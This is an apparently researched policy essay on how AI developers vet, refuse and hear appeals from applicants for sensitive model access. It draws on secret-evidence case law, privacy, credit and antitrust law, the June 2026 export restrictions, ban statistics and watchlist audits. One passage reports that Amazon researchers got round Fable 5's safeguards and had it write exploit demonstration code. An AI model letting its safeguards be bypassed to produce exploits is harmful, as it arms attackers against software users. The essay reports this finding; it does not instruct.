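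A British judge, in a passage that the House of Lords quoted, said that special advocates can usually test whether evidence is reliable and consistent and suggest innocent readings of it, but that they can't supply a fact that only the accused knows. In the virologist's case, the advocate might well argue that a thief could have used the card. But they couldn't find out, without asking the virologist, that the virologist had reported the card stolen in April and had a letter from the bank.

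Nine of the thirteen special advocates then serving told a parliamentary committee that the ban on communication left them with a very limited role in closed hearings. Canada had a looser rule in one of its procedures for deporting people on security grounds. The lawyer in the equivalent role could stay in touch with the person and their own lawyers even after reading the secret evidence.

The European Court combined the two safeguards. If the accused gets a decent gist before the advocate reads the secret file, the advocate can take an alibi or a bank letter into the closed hearing. Without a gist, the advocate protects the accused much less.

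An AI developer could hire outside lawyers for this role in its few hardest cases, if whoever sent the report agrees. It should let them send the applicant further questions after someone has checked that the wording reveals nothing confidential. A cheaper option for less sensitive material is to show the report to the applicant's lawyer, or to a security officer at their university, in return for a promise of confidentiality. Someone who knows the applicant's work may spot an innocent explanation that a stranger would miss. Eldridge's case worked in a similar way. He could not read the medical reports in his file, but any representative he chose could, even a friend with no legal training.

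### A ladder of disclosure

A developer has more choices than disclosing everything or nothing. The table shows five levels, using the report about the virologist's card.

| Level | What the virologist would receive | When a developer can defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The other company's report, with the card details and the requests made from the account | Normally, unless disclosure would cause a specific harm |
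| Redacted report | The same document without the matching technique or other customers' details | A few details are sensitive and the rest still makes sense |
| Gist | A new summary of the conduct, the dates and the suspected connection | The document's wording would expose a source or method |
| Category of concern | "We have concerns about your past use of AI services" | Any detail would identify someone at real risk of retaliation, or expose an active investigation |
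| Bare refusal | "We cannot approve your application" | The law forbids more, or the police have asked for silence until a stated date |

The developer should start with the fullest disclosure and record what harm justifies each reduction. The fact that another company sent the information in confidence does not by itself justify disclosing less, because that company may agree to share a gist if asked. It would be even easier if companies sent a disclosable summary with every warning, since they know which details are sensitive and can leave them out.

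An applicant who is told only the category of concern, or only that they were refused, has had no real chance to reply. The developer should therefore treat the confidential report as unanswered, give it less weight, and look harder for its own evidence. It should also consider supervised access instead of refusal. If it later becomes safe to say more, the developer should write to the applicant again without waiting for an appeal.

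At every level, what the developer tells the applicant has to be true. A developer that refuses someone because of a tip from the police should not blame a weak CV, since the applicant might then collect certificates that can't help. Saying "We cannot give our reasons" is unsatisfying, but it avoids misleading the applicant in this way.

### A gist for the virologist

The other developer doesn't want the virologist to know that it matched a payment card. A first attempt at a gist might read, "Another AI company has linked you to an account that it banned for dangerous work." This protects the method, but an honest virologist could only reply that they never had such an account, and a dangerous one would say the same.

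The solution is to ask about several possible connections at once, without saying which one the other company found:

> Before we decide on your application, we would like you to respond to a concern. In May 2026 another AI company closed an account because its user had asked for help with dangerous research on viruses. The company has information that connects you with the account. We do not know whether you used it, and we have not reached a conclusion. Between January and May, did you use, pay for or share an account with any AI company other than ours? During that time, did anyone else use your devices, passwords, email addresses, phone numbers or payment cards, with or without your permission? Please include any that you share with colleagues. If the answer to either question is yes, please tell us what happened and send any supporting evidence, such as a letter from a bank, a police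 report or a note from your laboratory manager. You have 30 days to reply and may ask for longer. If something prevents you from answering, please tell us what it is.

A virologist whose card was stolen could find a payment they didn't recognise in their statements for those months and ask the bank for a letter. If the laboratory shares one card, its manager could confirm this and list who had access. A virologist who ran the account for a legitimate project could send the grant and the biosafety approval. But if the dispute depended on exactly what the user had asked for, the gist would need to include more detail about the virus work.

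Compared with the allegations in the British detainees' cases, this gist is more specific than "you belong to an extremist group" but less specific than a meeting on a stated date. It avoids the problem faced by the men accused of raising money, because it tells the virologist what misconduct is suspected and uses a question to cover the missing link. Some honest people will still fail. Someone who never noticed a small fraudulent payment may skim the list and answer no. If another person's card was matched to the virologist by mistake, the virologist can only deny everything, so the developer should check for that mistake before sending the letter.

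The effect of vaguer wording can be estimated with the earlier invented numbers, in which 50 honest applicants and 3 dangerous ones have such a report against them. Suppose that one in ten dangerous applicants can always produce a convincing story, and that the share of honest applicants who can explain themselves depends on how much they know:

| What the developer discloses | Honest applicants who can explain | Honest applicants who can't | Chance that someone who can't explain is dangerous |
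|---|---|---|---|
| Category of concern only | 10% | 45 | 5.7% |
| The gist above | 70% | 15 | 15% |
| A gist that names the card | 90% | 5 | 35% |

If the developer gives only a category of concern, it learns nothing from the replies, because honest and dangerous applicants are equally likely to have a good one. The probability stays at 5.7%, as it was before anyone wrote to the virologist. Giving the gist clears 35 honest people. Naming the card would clear another ten, so protecting the matching technique leaves those ten uncleared. The other developer may think this is justified, since the technique might catch attackers for years. But that developer should have to make the argument to the adjudicator, who can then ask whether it would at least name the card to the virologist's bank.

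Dangerous applicants also learn from the gist that the other company has connected them with the banned account, and a careful one will replace every device, password and card on the list. However, the account is already closed, and a refusal alone would probably have prompted the same precautions.

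## What the law requires of a company that refuses access

A developer would send the virologist this letter mostly by choice. No general US law makes a private company hear a person's side, offer an appeal or explain why it won't sell them a product, and the court rulings on secret evidence bind governments. But the US government took part in some of the most important access decisions of 2026. Narrower laws on credit reports, personal data, discrimination, defamation and competition also cover parts of what developers do.

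### When a refusal counts as the government's decision

The Constitution's guarantee of due process restrains the government, not private companies. This is settled law, even for companies that people can't easily avoid. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania electricity company had cut off a woman's supply, and she argued that it owed her notice and a hearing first. Although the state regulated the company closely, the Supreme Court treated the disconnection as a private decision, so she had no due process claim. AI companies have more competitors and are regulated much less, so the same claim against one of them would be weaker.

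Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private body counts as part of the state only in a few circumstances, such as when it does a job that traditionally only governments do, when the government compels its decision, or when the two act jointly. The case concerned a non-profit that ran public television channels in Manhattan and had suspended two producers after complaints about their film. A government licence, contract or monopoly is not enough, nor is extensive regulation, according to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). An AI company therefore doesn't owe its customers due process just because it sells to the Pentagon.

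The clearest exception is when an official orders a developer to refuse someone. The refusal is then really the government's, and the person can challenge the government. Threats can have the same effect as orders. In a 2024 case, the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pushed insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court stressed that officials can violate the First Amendment by coercing others not to deal with a group the officials dislike. The ruling protects speech, so it would help a researcher whom an official wanted to punish for public criticism, but probably not the tester with the ransomware complaint.

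Joint action is harder to identify. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the government is responsible for a private decision if it gave such significant encouragement that the decision was in effect the government's own. An official probably doesn't meet that standard by passing on a warning and leaving the developer to judge it.

A company that refuses someone on an official list may be carrying out the government's decision or making its own. An airline that turns away someone on the no-fly list is obeying the government, which is why Latif and the other travellers sued the government. A developer is making its own decision if it chooses to consult a list and refuses people on it without a legal duty to do so.

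Even if the government was involved, applicants must also show that they lost something the Constitution protects. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police gave shopkeepers a flyer that named a man as an active shoplifter, although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not entitle him to due process. An agency that wrongly warned AI companies about a virologist could cite that case in its defense.

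### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

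| Date | What happened | Who could then use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In law, US citizens and permanent residents; in practice, nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce partly lifts the limits on Mythos 5 | Organisations on a government list, including their foreign employees |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases a preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | About 20 companies |
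| 30 June | Commerce withdraws its controls on both Anthropic models | Everyone for Fable 5, from 1 July; a set of US organisations for Mythos 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | Everyone |

In 2026 a developer was in the position of a refused applicant. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The concern came from a report by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

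The government saw the report differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the finding as serious and from a trusted partner, and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic could at least study Amazon's report and respond to it, while many of the applicants it refuses cannot study or respond to the reports against them.

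Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government does not publish these letters and had previously used them mostly for computer chips and chipmaking machines. Bloomberg obtained this one and published it four days later. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the restriction covered foreigners from every country.

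It was unclear whether the government had this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that export rules cover the release of technology, and that someone who sends a prompt sees only the answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up the model). Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

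The customers had even less chance to respond than Anthropic. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It told the court that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The export control statute exempts most decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so challengers mainly have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion was better placed to make these arguments than its developers in Canada, because foreigners outside the United States generally cannot claim constitutional rights.

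### How the government chose who got access

The 26 June letter made it explicit that the government was choosing who got access. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change that list "at any time". More than 100 organisations were on it, but *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the administration had not revealed how it vetted them or why it chose them. An American company missing from the annex would have a strong argument that the government had excluded it, since Anthropic needed a licence to serve the foreign employees of any organisation not on the list. It is less clear whether the company had lost anything that due process protects.

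GPT-5.6 is a more ambiguous case because OpenAI received a request rather than an order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 companies in the preview. Quartz (2026) described a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in July a White House official said "no such permission is required or granted" and cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

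These accounts have different legal consequences. If OpenAI picked its partners and told officials their names, an excluded company has no constitutional claim. If officials could strike names off, the company could argue that the decision was partly theirs. It could also argue that the request was an implied threat, since OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary pre-release reviews are, given what had happened to Anthropic. Neither argument is settled law, and a company that waited two weeks for a general release would struggle to show much harm.

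The restrictions ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious misuse and computing power for research. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what had satisfied officials when they partly relented in June. Representative Lori Trahan described the process as "No law. No process. No oversight" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

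*Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that more than 50 security professionals asked for the restrictions to end and for a transparent way to assess such risks in future. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but has called for a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Applicants whom Anthropic refuses could reasonably ask it for the same kind of process.

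### Government help with top-tier cyber applications

Government officials help with the review for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top cyber tier, but Anthropic makes the decision. Formally, this makes a refusal a private act, unlike the exclusion of companies from the June list.

Who made the decision to refuse a firm depends more on what officials did than on whose name is on the letter. If officials only supply facts about an applicant, Anthropic can weigh them like any other facts. If officials object to a firm, and Anthropic always refuses when they object, the firm could argue that the government made the decision. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days, but this firm wouldn't know whether its next application should address Anthropic's doubts or the government's.

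Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by recording, for each refusal, what the officials contributed and whether it would have refused without their input. That record might help the refused firm sue the government, so both Anthropic and the officials may prefer not to keep it.

### Credit reporting law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates "consumer reports", which consumer reporting agencies supply to help others decide whether a person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions. These reports contain information about the person's finances, character, reputation or way of life. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others, either for money or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis".

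A direct warning from one developer to another is probably not a consumer report, because the Act excludes information that comes only from the sender's own dealings with the person. The Frontier Model Forum is a harder case, because a non-profit starts to look like a consumer reporting agency if it pools several members' warnings about individuals and other members use them to judge applicants. The forum could reply that it collects mostly technical information for security, not to decide who qualifies for anything. Many applicants also want access for business, and some courts have held that reports for business transactions fall outside the Act. The Act therefore arguably applies to the forum, but the law is not settled.

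If the Act did apply, a developer that refused the virologist because of such a report would have to tell the virologist which agency supplied it and how to get a free copy and dispute its contents. The agency would normally have 30 days to investigate a dispute, and would have to delete anything it could not verify. The virologist would not necessarily learn the developer's full reasons for the refusal.

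The Act clearly applies when a testing firm pays another company to run background checks on the firm's staff, which firms will often do to qualify for Red Team Access. The firm needs a tester's written permission before the check. If it plans to keep the tester off the team because of the result, it must first give the tester a copy of the report. A tester may therefore have more rights regarding the firm's background check than regarding the AI company's secret file.

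In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court limited who can recover damages for a false match. TransUnion, a credit agency, compared people's names with the Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. The Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not recover because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

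### Personal data in Europe

People in the European Union have much stronger rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to an American developer that offers them its models. Under it, they can ask the developer for their personal data and any available information about where it came from. A company that gets data about someone from a third party must normally tell that person within a month. These rights belong to individuals, so a testing firm can't use them, but each of its testers can.

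A company need not volunteer the information if doing so would seriously impair the purpose of collecting it. When someone asks for a copy, the company can withhold parts that would harm other people's rights or reveal trade secrets, and EU countries can add exemptions for security and the investigation of crime. But according to the regulation's preamble, protecting trade secrets should not lead a company to refuse all information. A developer could probably withhold how another company matches payment cards, but would find it harder to justify hiding that the other company had reported the virologist.

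The regulation also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. When such decisions are allowed, the person can usually demand human review and contest the result. A company can't avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled for drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud, because the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's top court held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a developer that sends others an automated risk score might share responsibility for their refusals.

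In 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. If the credit company claimed this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see. Being refused access to a biology model arguably matters more than being refused a phone contract, but there is no rule that every refused AI applicant is significantly affected.

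Under another provision, companies may generally process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where the law specifically allows it. A shared database of people whom developers suspect of writing ransomware might break this rule, though lawyers could dispute whether a suspicion counts as data about an offence.

The EU's Digital Services Act is less useful to new applicants, because it would mainly help someone whose existing account the developer had suspended. When a company that stores users' content suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must give the user a statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on. It has to identify anyone who reported the user only if this is strictly necessary. A developer that stores conversations might count as such a company, though this is debatable. The Act's duty to run a complaints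 system applies to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and a chatbot fits that description less well.

### Discrimination and defamation

Discrimination law applies to new applicants too. A federal civil rights statute, Section 1981, bars private companies from refusing a contract because of someone's race, which includes ancestry and ethnic background. California's Unruh Act is broader and also bars businesses from discriminating based on citizenship or immigration status. A developer can't escape these laws by relying on a confidential report, but the applicant may not be able to prove discrimination without seeing the report.

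A government order to exclude foreigners gives a company a defence for doing so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. A company that kept those controls after the order ended could not rely on the same defence.

Defamation law applies to the company that sends the report, since a false statement that a tester attacked a hospital could damage the tester's reputation. In many states, the sender has a qualified privilege when it warns someone who shares an interest in the matter, but it loses that privilege if it acts maliciously or tells people who have no need to know. A true statement such as "We banned this account in May" is not defamatory by itself, but adding "for terrorism" could make it so.

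In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages against a credit agency that had falsely told five customers that Greenmoss, a construction company, was bankrupt. A 17-year-old employee of the agency had mistaken a former Greenmoss worker's bankruptcy for the company's. The agency sent a correction but refused to tell Greenmoss who had received the false report. Greenmoss had learned of the mistake only because its bank mentioned the report. A virologist who is refused access without explanation may never learn of a similar mistake, and so may not know that there is anyone to sue.

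### Refusals shared between competitors

A single company can generally choose its customers. Competitors who agree not to serve someone risk breaking antitrust law, because their agreement could be a group boycott. But competitors can lawfully share some information if they don't agree how to use it. In 1925 the Supreme Court ruled that cement makers had acted lawfully when they exchanged details of customers' contracts, to stop builders from fraudulently ordering too much cement, and lists of customers who were late with payments. The ruling rested partly on the fact that the companies had not agreed on how to treat anyone on the lists.

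This suggests that AI companies can share facts fairly safely, legally speaking, if each makes its own decision. Agreeing to refuse anyone whom one member has banned would be much riskier, though a court might still accept the agreement if the danger were serious and the rule narrow. Courts decide most of these cases by weighing harms and benefits, so nobody can be certain of the outcome in advance.

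The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including the "safety zones" they described. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on what should replace them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Companies can ask the agencies to review a plan, but Just Security points out that reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect cooperation on safety. If it does, it should add safeguards for individuals, such as a duty to pass on corrections, because an antitrust exemption would remove one of the few limits on a shared blacklist.

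### "In its sole discretion"

Contracts mostly favour the developer. The terms of OpenAI's biology programme let it take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, "in its sole discretion", including ending access without a refund. Anthropic's rule for its cyber programme is slightly narrower because it depends on Anthropic seeing a breach of its policies. A customer who lost access because of another company's report could argue that Anthropic itself had not seen a breach.

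Courts in many states expect a company to use its discretion under a contract honestly. A developer might therefore lose in court if it cut off a paying customer to help that customer's rival and claimed it did so for safety. But courts rarely use this principle to override clear contract terms, and it doesn't help an applicant who hasn't signed a contract.

### Why banks can't explain, and AI companies usually can

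American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction involves crime, and federal law forbids them to tell the customer about the report. The same law protects them from being sued over it. A bank that later closes the account might therefore say almost nothing, even to an innocent customer. However, the law doesn't require the bank to close the account, and the bank can discuss the underlying transactions as long as it doesn't reveal the report.

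Banks can also warn each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism under a separate federal scheme. Its rules expressly let the recipient use a warning to decide whether to open or keep an account, and protect banks from lawsuits if they follow the rules. The Frontier Model Forum has no such clear permission for decisions about access.

British banks closed about 45,000 accounts in the year to 2017 and more than 343,000 in the year to 2022, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. The figures don't show how many of these customers had done anything wrong. For contracts made from 28 April 2026, banks must usually give 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. There are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime, so the customers a bank suspects most may still be told less than others.

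American reforms have focused on account closures for political reasons. An executive order of August 2025 told regulators to stop encouraging banks to drop customers who might harm the banks' reputations. That December, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, such as oil, firearms and cryptocurrency. Neither step lets a bank tell a customer about a suspicious activity report.

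An AI developer has no general duty of silence like the one banks have. A court order, classified information or a promise of confidentiality to another company may stop it from explaining a particular refusal. Otherwise the developer is free to tell the virologist about the banned account, and it can't truthfully say that the law forbids this.

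## Hearing appeals and measuring how often decisions are wrong

The law seldom requires developers to explain or reconsider a refusal. A refused applicant's options depend mostly on the developers' own rules, which in late 2026 offered little beyond the chance to apply again.

### What refused applicants can do now

In August 2026 OpenAI told people who had failed Daybreak verification that it did not support retries or appeals. By late November it had removed that statement. Applicants may now try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but support staff still can't override or explain the result, and OpenAI still describes no way to appeal.

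The technical fault that removed some Daybreak Blue users' access in August shows how frustrating this can be. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person described losing access after more than a month. Support staff blamed the fault and told the user to reapply. The user reapplied and was found ineligible, and support staff said they could not reset this result or restore the earlier approval. The user had no way to find out whether the fault had let in someone who never qualified, the second check was wrong, or the requirements had changed in between.

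In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user asked whether anyone had compared the result in OpenAI's records with the result from Persona, the company that checked the user's identity. The user said support staff replied several times without addressing the question. Someone with access to both records could probably have answered it in minutes.

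OpenAI does hear appeals from people whose whole account it has deactivated. On the appeal form, it asks them when someone else might have used the account and asks for details of any card payments they don't recognise. A similar form would suit the virologist, whose card may have paid for a stranger's account.

Anthropic lets people reapply to its cyber programme seven days after a refusal. They can't edit or withdraw a submitted application, but they can download a copy to check what they told the company the first time. Reapplying can help a firm that forgot a certificate or applied from the wrong account, but not one refused because of a report it doesn't know about.

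People who fail the identity check get several attempts and can then use a help form, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. People whom Anthropic has banned from Claude can appeal to its Safeguards team through a separate form.

### What Anthropic's ban figures mean

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans equal about 10.6% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans, but neither percentage is necessarily the rate at which bans were wrong.

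The 10.6% covers only bans that people appealed. These are probably wrong more often than other bans, because someone who knows they are innocent has more reason to appeal than a spammer who can quickly open another account. The 0.4% is probably too low, because it counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct. Some innocent people will have given up, missed the form or moved to another company's model.

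About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, so any estimate of the total number of wrongful bans depends on what we assume about the other 96.5%. The published figures are consistent with Anthropic having wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, if none of the bans without an appeal was wrong, or 1.2 million, if they were wrong as often as the appealed bans.

Using even those two totals to estimate how often bans are wrong requires assuming that the people who hear appeals are always right. A reviewer may uphold a wrong ban because the user couldn't see the evidence and so couldn't answer it, or lift a correct one because the user gave a persuasive explanation. The dates also don't quite match, because some appeals will concern bans from the previous year and some of June's appeals were probably still open when the period ended.

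The figures don't give the share of honest users who get banned, either. To calculate that, Anthropic would also have to know how many honest users it has.

Bans also differ from programme refusals. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy or its terms, or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, as it did with the two toxin researchers. A successful appeal may therefore establish only where the user lives. A banned user loses Claude entirely, whereas a refused applicant keeps the ordinary models. The evidence for a ban often comes from the account's activity, but a new applicant may have no activity to examine. Anthropic gives no figures for programme refusals alongside its figures for bans.

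The company could make both sets of numbers much more useful by recording why each decision changed. A ban counts as overturned whether the company banned the wrong person or the user later sent a new document, but only the first is clearly the company's mistake.

### What auditors found in a secret watchlist

Someone has to review the files to find mistakes that nobody has complained about. Auditors have done this with the American government's terrorist watchlist, which combined several agencies' lists in 2004 and feeds the no-fly list, visa checks and police databases.

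In 2007 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General audited the Terrorist Screening Center, which keeps the list. The auditors tested 105 records that had already passed the centre's routine checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. They also reviewed complaints from people who thought the list had caused them trouble. The centre had investigated these complaints and decided that 45% of the records involved needed changing or deleting. It took an average of 67 days to close a complaint, partly because agencies that used the list were slow to update their own copies.

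The centre had also just reviewed the whole no-fly list, which shrank from 71,872 records to 34,230. It recommended moving 22,412 records to a list for extra screening at airports, and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. So it still had concerns about most of the people it took off the no-fly list, but no longer thought they needed to be kept off planes. A developer that reviewed its refusals might similarly find many applicants it should have given a lower tier of access instead.

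Two years later, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General examined 216 terrorism investigations at three FBI offices for *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). In 15% of them, agents had failed to put a suspect on the watchlist as FBI policy required. The office also checked 85 closed cases. The suspect was still wrongly on the list in 7 of these, and the FBI had removed the suspect late in 61, after 60 days on average. The FBI had handled only 17 properly.

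Nobody took real responsibility for some records. The FBI's fingerprint division had forwarded the names of roughly 50,000 military detainees, but its officials regarded them as the Defense Department's nominations and did not review them. Many of the names came with little or no explanation of the link to terrorism, and the division had no process for updating or removing them. A developer that passes on another company's warning can likewise create a record that every recipient expects somebody else to correct.

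The percentages in these audits need as much care as Anthropic's.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it isn't the share of people wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (2007) | Routinely checked records with errors or inconsistencies | The error could be a wrong detail about a real suspect |
| 45% (2007) | Records behind complaints that needed changing or deleting | People who complain aren't typical, and some changes were only updates |
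| 35% (2009) | FBI identities filed under outdated or non-terrorism labels | Some belonged to people the FBI was still investigating |
| 57% (2009) | People sampled from those oddly labelled records whom the FBI should have removed or could no longer justify listing | The auditors took the sample from the records most likely to be wrong |

The 35% error rate that the FBI's inspector general reported for the terrorist watchlist applied only to about 68,700 identities that came from the FBI. That is roughly 24,000 identities, and one person can have several. The whole list held about 400,000 people. In *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*, the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, wrongly inferred that the government was misidentifying hundreds of thousands of people as terrorists.

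Still, the auditors found people whom the mistakes had harmed. The FBI removed one group of 59 people from the list after the auditors asked about them. They had stayed on it for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two were dead, and officials had encountered ten of the others a total of 49 times after they should have been removed.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, was finishing a doctorate at Stanford University when an FBI agent nominated her for several watchlists in November 2004. The agent meant to have her screened more closely at airports and when she applied for visas. The form asked him to tick the lists she should not be on, but he ticked the ones he wanted her on, and so put her on the no-fly list by mistake. Judge Alsup found in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) that the agent learned of his mistake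 only when her lawyers questioned him under oath in September 2013.

In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed her in front of her 14-year-old daughter and held her for about two hours. She was still recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. An official told her she was off the no-fly list, and she flew out the next day. Two months later she tried to return from Malaysia to see her thesis adviser, who was very ill, and learned that the US government had revoked her student visa. She had still not been able to return when the court ruled in 2014.

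Ibrahim sued in January 2006. The government repeatedly argued that she had no right to bring the case, and she had to win two appeals before it went to trial in December 2013. Her elder daughter, an American citizen due to testify, couldn't board her flight to the trial because of a separate government error, which officials soon corrected. At trial the government conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat and never had been. In an order quoted by Papers, Please! (2014), Alsup compared the mistake to a surgeon "amputating the wrong digit". In KQED's *S.F. Judge Orders Malaysian Professor Removed From U.S. Watch List*, a legal scholar said no federal court had previously found the procedures for getting off the list unconstitutional.

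A second official who only reread the form would probably have missed the error, because a nomination to the no-fly list looks the same whether or not the agent intended it, so someone had to ask him. The government fought hard to protect its secrets, and Alsup let it withhold nearly all of the classified documents, but none of them contained the mistake. The trial used no classified evidence, and Alsup reproduced part of the form in his published opinion.

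### Why refusals leave no outcome data

Audits can show that a record is wrong or out of date, but they usually can't show what a refused person would have done with access. This is the main obstacle to measuring how often vetting decisions are wrong, as it is with security clearances.

Suppose a developer refuses all 53 applicants who have a report like the virologist's, and a year later none of them has misused its model. Because they had no access to it, this would be true whether all 53 were attackers or none were. Banks have the same difficulty with loans, since they never see whether a person they turned down would have repaid.

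A bad rule can become permanent because adjudicators can study which warning signs predict misuse only among the people they admit. If they always refuse applicants with a card report, they will never see the honest ones behave well, which would have shown that the rule was too strict, and they may grow more confident in it each year. Some evidence arrives later, when the police arrest a refused applicant or another company admits one without incident. But arrests are rare, and a careful attacker admitted elsewhere can behave well for a long time.

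A refusal can follow from the evidence and still exclude an honest person. If an adjudicator refuses people who each have a 15% chance of being dangerous, about 85 of every 100 people refused will be honest, even if the adjudicator judged every case correctly. A developer should therefore measure both how often its decisions fail to follow from the evidence and how many honest people it refuses even when they do.

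### Four partial remedies

The simplest check is to have an independent reviewer decide a random sample of refused applications again without seeing the first decision. The sample has to be random because people who appeal aren't typical, but it doesn't need to be large. If the reviewer would have approved 10 out of 100 refused applications, the share for all refusals is probably between about 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to show whether the developer has a serious problem. Reviewers should also re-examine some approvals, because checking only refusals would miss applicants who were wrongly approved.

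How thoroughly reviewers check each record matters more than how many they check. The watchlist auditors found errors in 38% of routinely checked records but almost none in 15 records from the full review of the no-fly list. They also found that some of the centre's analysts read all the documents behind a record while others relied on a summary. A reviewer who only rereads a false report will usually believe it too, so for at least some of the sample, reviewers should call the originator and ask the applicant for their account.

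The developer can plant test applications for which it already knows the right decision. A colleague could apply as an invented testing firm, attach an alarming report that has an innocent explanation, and see whether the adjudicator asks for that explanation. Another application could include good certificates but name a client who, if called, denies having hired the firm. These tests can show how often adjudicators skip an obvious phone call, but not how often real attackers get in, because attackers may use tricks the testers haven't thought of. The developer must also make sure that an invented report never reaches another company, where someone might match it to a real person.

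Supervised trial access comes closest to producing real outcomes. The developer randomly picks some applicants it would otherwise refuse, admits them with a person checking sensitive requests, and sees what they do. If it admitted 10 of the 53 applicants with card reports, there would be a 47% chance that at least one was dangerous. The developer would also learn very little from ten uneventful trials, since they would happen more than half the time even if the card report were as informative as it thought. Trials make more sense for a common, fairly weak ground for refusal, such as thin credentials for a lower cyber tier. A developer should not run them with its most dangerous biology capabilities.

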